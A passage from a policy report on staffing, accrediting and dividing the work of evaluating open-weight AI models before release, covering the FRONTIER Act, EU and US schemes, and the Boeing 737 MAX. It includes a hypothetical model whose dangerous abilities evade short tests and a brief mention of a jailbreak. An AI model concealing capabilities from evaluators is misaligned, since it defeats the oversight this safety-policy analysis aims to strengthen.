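| All 30 | 1,440 | 36 | $16.7 million | 64, if eight coincide |
| All 30, and another evaluator repeats six | 1,728 | 43 | $20.0 million | 64 |
| The 10 beyond the open frontier | 540 | 14 | $6.5 million | 24, if three coincide |
| Those 10, and another evaluator repeats two | 636 | 16 | $7.4 million | 24 |

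The repeat evaluations follow the Gujarat idea of re-checking a random fifth. They do not raise peak demand for evaluators because the second evaluator can wait for a quiet period after publication.

On these assumptions, the UK AI Security Institute could staff the narrower mandate with about a seventh of its technical staff. The EU's safety unit would need about a third of its staff, who must also supervise closed models. The American centre would have to spend roughly two-thirds of its budget on the mandate. Covering all thirty models would strain even the UK institute, because thirty more evaluations a year would more than triple its average so far.

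The narrower mandate depends on a reliable first comparison. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came from further training alone, so a week of testing a model as shipped could miss a lot. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

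This seems to conflict with Khan's view that computing costs less than scarce experts and classified facilities. Khan is probably right about the tests that institutes run now. One long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so a thousand would cost about $46,000, a tenth of the annual cost of one AVERI employee. But the institute's warning concerns tests that give a model far more computing per attempt. Khan's comparison also assumes that evaluators only run models, whereas a worst-case test of open weights involves training them, which could cost much more for the largest models.

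Automation may reduce the number of testers needed. In its plan, OpenAI expects assessors to use AI in their reviews, and AI agents can already do much of the work of running benchmarks and reading records of what a model did. If this cut the time for a full evaluation from six weeks to three, thirty evaluations would need 18 testers instead of 36. The savings would be smaller in biology, where experts have to judge answers and volunteers have to attempt tasks. Automation also creates a conflict of interest to manage, because the best AI assistants come from companies that compete with the developers of open-weight models.

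### Does accreditation create evaluators or hold them up?

An accreditation scheme can increase the supply of evaluators by guaranteeing customers to anyone who qualifies. But it can also reduce supply, at least for some years, if the authority approves evaluators more slowly than the law creates work for them. Two existing schemes have had this problem.

The first example is European medical devices. A manufacturer of any device riskier than a simple bandage generally needs a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, usually private, that national authorities designate to check products. In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules and made every existing notified body apply again. A national authority and experts from the Commission and other member states jointly examined each applicant. The first body was designated under the new rules in January 2019, and by January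 2023 there were 36.

By October 2022 these bodies had received 8,120 applications for the new certificates and issued 1,990, according to the Commission's proposal to change the law. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. Manufacturers were partly to blame, because many applied late or sent incomplete files. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, leaving devices on sale under the old rules so that hospitals would not run short.

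The Pentagon's scheme for checking its suppliers' cybersecurity, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), started slowly. The Pentagon published the first version in January 2020, but no firm was authorised to carry out assessments until the middle of 2021. That November, the Pentagon decided to let most suppliers assess themselves instead. Its 2024 rule estimated that about 76,600 companies would still need an outside certificate, which lasts three years, so assessors would have to complete about 25,500 assessments a year. The roughly 80 firms authorised as of autumn 2025 would each have to complete about 320 a year, or more than six a week.

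The government caused part of the delay. Private assessors were meant to spare officials the work of checking thousands of suppliers, but a Pentagon team has to assess each firm's own security before the firm may assess anyone under CMMC.

Both schemes eventually attracted new firms, so accreditation can create supply, but this took years and the legal deadlines came sooner. Far fewer AI models would need evaluation. A few evaluators with a dozen testers each could cover thirty models a year, so a backlog of thousands is unlikely. The greater danger is a slow first approval. If an authority took 20 months to approve its first evaluator, as the EU did with medical devices, then at thirty releases a year, fifty models would be published in the meantime.

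Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements, which could shorten this delay. Within a few months, an authority could approve a security firm to test models for hacking capabilities, without waiting for the firm to hire biologists. The developer would then need more than one evaluator, and the law would have to assign responsibility for the overall judgement. A government could also issue provisional approvals to organisations with a record of published tests. That would bring in evaluators sooner, but officials would have to withdraw approval from any that proved weak while developers depended on them.

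### FRONTIER's starting condition

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a very large developer's main duty would be to hire an IVO. The deadline would be one year after the first licence goes to an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after the developer reaches the size threshold, whichever is later. The requirement for a lighter compliance audit would take effect a year after enactment, even if there were too few auditors.

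The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report to Congress each year on how many IVOs had licences, whether they could meet demand, and what kept others out of the market. For example, if the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence on 1 January 2028, the duty would take effect by 1 January 2029. The GAO's first report would be due on 1 March 2028, so Congress would have ten months to respond to a shortage before any developer was in breach.

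This is a better design than the fixed deadline for medical devices, but it has two weaknesses. First, licensing a single IVO, even one with room for only one client, would start the compliance period for every developer. If six developers needed an IVO and the only licensed one could take two, the other four would face daily penalties even though no licensed evaluator had room for them. The bill's section on IVOs lacks the EU code's exception for developers that search for an evaluator and cannot find one. Congress could fix this by delaying the duty until licensed IVOs together had room for every developer it covered.

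The opposite problem is that the duty would never begin if the government never licensed an IVO. That could happen if the Under Secretary set the standard very high, or if an administration that disliked the law left applications undecided. A back-up date, after which a government evaluator would do the work, would remove the incentive to delay.

The number of licences could also overstate capacity. Because IVOs could subcontract, five of them might all rely on the same small biology laboratory. The Under Secretary could spot the overlap in their licence applications, and the GAO could count specialists as well as licences.

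A shortage of evaluators would also weaken the threat of losing a licence. If there were three IVOs of equal size, revoking one licence would remove a third of evaluation capacity and leave several developers without an evaluator. Officials might then tolerate poor work to keep the system running.

### Would private pay solve the shortage?

The usual argument for private evaluators is that they can pay market salaries and governments cannot. Special hiring powers like those Congress gave the US semiconductor programme would let the American centre recruit faster, but Khan thinks they would not close the pay gap with industry.

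Private firms and government institutes recruit evaluators from the same small pool, so higher pay at the firms does not by itself increase the number of evaluators. If an IVO hired five testers from an American centre of about 21 people, the centre would lose almost a quarter of its staff and the country would have as many testers as before. The government would also have fewer officials able to judge whether an IVO's methods were sound.

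Government and private evaluators draw people from the same AI companies. The chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, Jade Leung, previously led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and AVERI's, Miles Brundage, both came from OpenAI. The early recruits to the EU's safety unit included people from Google, the research organisation RAND and the British institute, according to Transformer.

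These careers also suggest that pay is only part of the explanation. The British institute hired senior people from leading developers, although it presumably could not match their previous pay. Computing power, early access to models and a clear purpose probably helped attract them. The American centre also has early access to models, but its budget is small and the White House removed a director within a week. Those are reasons other than pay for a good researcher to stay away.

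Private pay increases the number of qualified evaluators when it draws people out of the AI companies or persuades people in related fields to retrain. Hiring from AI companies is difficult because an IVO's income comes from fees paid by the same companies that would be bidding against it for staff. Retraining is more promising. Cybersecurity is a large profession, and an experienced security tester could probably learn to evaluate a model's hacking skills in months. Biologists who understand dangerous pathogens are much rarer. Governments can pay for training too, and newcomers can already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, instead of building their own tools.

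Independence rules can shrink the pool further. Khan thinks a credible evaluator has to hire from the leading laboratories, which makes recusals and cooling-off periods necessary. A broad rule barring anyone who had worked for any AI developer in the past two years would exclude many of the best candidates. A narrower rule, against judging a recent employer, would exclude few evaluators of open-weight models, because many of the strongest models come from Chinese companies that few Western evaluators have worked for. But a former OpenAI employee who still owns shares in the company could profit from a harsh report on a free competitor, so evaluators should also have to sell such shares before they test anything.

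## Ways to divide the work between government and private evaluators

Few serious proposals leave evaluation entirely to either government or private firms. OpenAI's plan adds certified private assessors to a government testing centre, and the FRONTIER Act has officials license the private organisations it relies on. Mixed schemes differ in who tests the model, who checks the tester and who decides whether the developer may publish.

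### Lessons from other high-risk industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine existing audit systems, eight American and one European, to find a sensible division of labour. The systems cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each system, the paper examines who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public bodies do much of all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

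The researchers explain the difference mainly by what they call criticality. An audit is more critical when the risks are uncertain, when outsiders could suffer serious harm, when it is costly to verify a company's claims, and when the information involved is sensitive. They turn this into three steps for AI:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. A developer may choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
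2. Ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits that need no sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Pick the type of auditor that fits both answers.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in tests that concern national security or similarly grave risks, use sensitive information, or need access to a model's inner workings. Supervised private evaluators could audit companies' governance and security and run some "black-box" tests, in which the evaluator only sends prompts and reads the answers.

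They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU would need hundreds of public staff. They scaled the staffing of other regulators to an American AI industry then worth about $25 billion, and call the result a rough approximation. The estimate is far higher than the 14 to 36 testers in the earlier calculation for open-weight releases, partly because it also covers closed models, company audits and the supervision of private auditors.

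The study shows how industries divide the work but, as it acknowledges, not whether the division keeps people safe. It assumes that a system works better when the auditor suits the risk. Aviation is a reason not to rely too heavily on that assumption. It ranks among the most public of the nine systems, but its regulator had handed much of the work to the manufacturer before two new airliners crashed.

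### Does this reasoning hold for open weights?

Stein and colleagues recommend open-weight models as practice material for auditors who cannot get access to closed ones, but open-weight models are not their main subject. Their division of work between government and private evaluators depends a good deal on access, which is no longer an obstacle once a model's weights are published. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can inspect and alter its inner workings, so a rule based on access alone would assign even the most dangerous tests to private evaluators.

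The other parts of criticality favor government evaluators. With open weights, a mistake does more lasting harm, a proper test costs more, and the test itself may produce a dangerous version of the model that the evaluator has to guard. But thirty major releases a year is a lot of work for a small institute, which strengthens the case for private help.

A better rule for open weights would assign tests according to what the evaluator has to know or make. The government would control tests that need classified knowledge or produce a dangerous altered model. Private firms could run most of the others, but the government would still need to check the first comparison with existing models, even though it looks like the kind of routine black-box test that Stein and colleagues would leave to the market. If a low score exempts a model from full evaluation, a mistakenly low score means that nobody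 runs the more demanding tests.

### Four mixed designs

| Design | Who tests | Who checks the tester | Who decides on release | Nearest real example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by risk | Government for the gravest risks, private firms for the rest | Government checks the firms | The developer now; an official under a mandate | American testing agreements |
| Private tests, public repeats | Accredited firms | Government repeats a sample | Whoever the law names | US approval of radio devices |
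| Government with contractors | Public staff and hired specialists | The public body that hired them | The developer, unless the public body steps in | EU AI Office tender |
| Inspected auditors | Private auditors | A separate oversight body | The developer or a regulator | Oversight of US company auditors |

One option is to **split the work by risk**. American practice already resembles this, although no law established it. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes the government side of its testing partnerships as focused on national security. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research study autonomy and deception under their own arrangements with developers. This split uses classified knowledge where it is most useful, but a danger that spans two subjects could be missed if each evaluator assumes the other has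 covered it.

**Private evaluation with government retesting.** In the United States, private bodies approve most new radio equipment, and the Federal Communications Commission can call in a device and retest it. No government yet does this routinely for AI. FRONTIER's ad hoc assessments would allow it, and the Gujarat trial showed the value of choosing the repeats at random. If officials repeat a random fifth of all evaluations, the chance that they repeat at least one of a firm's *n* evaluations is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. For five evaluations that is 67%, which should worry a careless firm, but the chance that they retest any single model is only 20%.

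**Government with contractors.** The EU AI Office has gone furthest with this design. Its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and broader effects on society. The sixth covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents. Contractors on the five risk lots run workshops to set danger thresholds, build tests that only the European Commission may see, and carry out red-teaming or uplift studies on request.

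A consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, won the weapons lot. Over three years, it will assess frontier models and build tests, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The lot on society runs until the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the whole tender at €9.08 million. Spread evenly over six lots and three years, that is about €500,000 per lot per year, roughly what AVERI budgets for one employee. This can pay for good tests and occasional studies, but hardly for retraining every large open-weight model that is released.

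Two governments' evaluations can also be less independent than they look if they share a contractor. SecureBio (2026) had won a contract to build biological evaluations for the American centre before it joined the European consortium. If both governments found a model harmless in biology, they might be relying on tests that miss the same dangers. SecureBio also helped to review OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, so the Commission would need to know which developers its contractors have worked with. Sharing a contractor still makes sense when so few organisations have the expertise, provided that somebody else repeats the most important tests.

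The American centre also has an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for secure computing. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research on evaluating a model while the model, the data or the test questions stay confidential. OpenMined does not test models for the government under the agreement, but the research could still be useful for open weights. Before release, a developer in Beijing or Paris that would refuse to send a foreign institute its weights might let the institute run tests remotely. After release, when only the test questions are still secret, an institute could use such methods to let a contractor run a test without seeing them.

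**Inspected auditors.** Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit to oversee AI auditors, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It inspects the private firms that audit listed companies, and can fine them or bar them from the work. A government would approve the AI non-profit's standards, but the non-profit could pay more than government salaries. It would revoke the credentials of poor auditors, and might have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions match. To guard against capture, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, and reserving many seats for people from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

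The proposal doubts that governments can keep enough specialists and argues against giving any single institution too much power over AI oversight, but it also considers a purely private system inadequate. Although it was written for closed models, redoing an audit would be easier with open weights because the second auditor could download the model. But an inspector who reviews finished audits usually arrives after the model is published, so the inspection may improve the auditor's next report but does nothing about a model the auditor has already let through.

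### How delegation failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

All four designs depend on a body with public authority that can tell good work from bad. When that body can't, the result can be deadly, as it was when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. The FAA lets authorised employees of a manufacturer approve parts of a design on its behalf, and Boeing staff did some of this work on the MAX. The aircraft had a new software function, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. In both crashes, false readings from that sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

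The FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review the approval. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other, while MCAS grew from a fairly mild function into a much more aggressive one. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a further analysis, which would probably have shown that the tail surface MCAS moved could overpower the one the pilots used to raise the nose.

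Part of the problem was that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had two technical staff for each aircraft programme, as FlightGlobal reported. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who held FAA authority, according to Insurance Journal (2019). But it said the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is sufficiently engaged, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure were harsher and blamed regulatory capture.

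The comparison with AI is imperfect. Boeing's delegates worked for Boeing, whereas an IVO would be a separate company, though one that depends on developers' fees. Regulators could also ground the aircraft, as the FAA did three days after the second crash, but nobody can recall model weights once they are published.

Because the MAX was a variant of an older aircraft, the review focused on what had changed and what those changes affected. The sensor drew little attention because it was an old part, even though MCAS depended on it. A rule that exempts an open-weight model because it resembles an earlier one risks the same mistake, as the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows.

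The FAA's problem was more that too few of its engineers saw the whole design than that they did not understand aircraft. With AI, officials could also lose the skill itself, because methods change within months and officials who only read other people's reports will soon fall behind. Stein and colleagues advise government institutes to build expertise by doing audits themselves. The public side would therefore need to run a few complete evaluations each year under any of the four designs, including the retraining, even if private firms could do them more cheaply.

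### One release under two designs

Suppose a developer submits an open-weight model on 15 April and plans to publish it on 1 June. The model has three dangerous abilities that nobody knows about. It refuses to discuss dangerous viruses, but after a week of further training it gives expert help with growing one. It looks ordinary in short hacking tests but can complete long attacks on a network when given far more computing power per attempt. It can also fool the software that DNA suppliers use to screen for suspicious orders, which takes some knowledge of both biology and computing. The law lets an official stop publication if an evaluator reports a serious danger.

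| Hidden ability | Split by risk | Private tests, a random fifth repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Help with viruses after retraining | The government team finds it | The firm misses it; a repeat would find it |
| Long network attacks | The firm's short tests miss it | The firm misses it; a repeat finds it only with long runs |
| Fooling DNA order screening | Each team leaves it to the other | The firm may find it, because one team covers both subjects |

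If government and private firms split the work by risk, a government team tests the model's biological abilities and a private firm tests its hacking abilities. The government team retrains the model, finds that it can help with viruses and reports this in mid-May, and the official stops the release. The developer removes the biological knowledge and resubmits the model in the autumn. This satisfies the government team, but the firm only repeats its short tests, which miss the model's ability to attack networks, and the developer publishes it with that ability intact.

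Under the other design, a single firm tests everything. It removes the refusals but does not retrain the model, and it uses short hacking tests to save money. Unless it happens to notice the problem with DNA orders, it files a favourable report. There is then a one-in-five chance that officials select the model for repeat testing. If they do, and finish before 1 June, they find the help with viruses and stop the release. Otherwise the weights go online with all three abilities. If repeat testing starts after publication, the firm may lose its licence, but it is too late to protect anyone from this model.

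The split by risk is therefore much better at stopping a particular biological danger, if the government has biologists free in April and May. Random repeats are better at exposing a firm that skimps on testing across many models. A law could use both, with public testers doing all the biology tests and repeating a random fifth of the private hacking tests before release. Somebody would also need to read all the results together and look for dangers that span more than one subject, which the FAA failed to do with MCAS.

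### Who makes the final decision?

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, compares mandatory vetting by the American centre with vetting by licensed IVOs. The centre has clear lines of authority and easier access to classified information. However, government agencies can take years over decisions that AI developers need within months, and a White House that controls releases could abuse that power. IVOs might work faster and be better insulated from politics. But they would find it harder to get classified information, and could become rubber stamps because developers pay them.

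Sexton argues that both government and private evaluation need a much stronger public centre, with at least $100 million a year, but does not choose between them. The memo puts the centre's current budget at $15 million, while the Associated Press puts it at $10 million.

The political advantage of IVOs is smaller than it first appears. Sexton points out that FRONTIER would leave emergency orders to the Commerce Secretary, so a political appointee would still decide whether to act on a private evaluator's warning. Officials may also fail to use good evaluations. In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a jailbreak and reported it to officials who, by Sexton's account, had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

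Sexton also wants decisions to be time-limited and as reversible as possible, with trusted defenders getting access first. For open-weight models, early access is feasible if the developer hosts the model for a few weeks before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. But only a decision to ban publication can be reversed, because published weights cannot be recalled.

FRONTIER does not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model, a gap Sexton also finds. Combining government and private evaluators does not fill it. A law for open weights would have to specify who makes that decision and what happens if that person misses the deadline.
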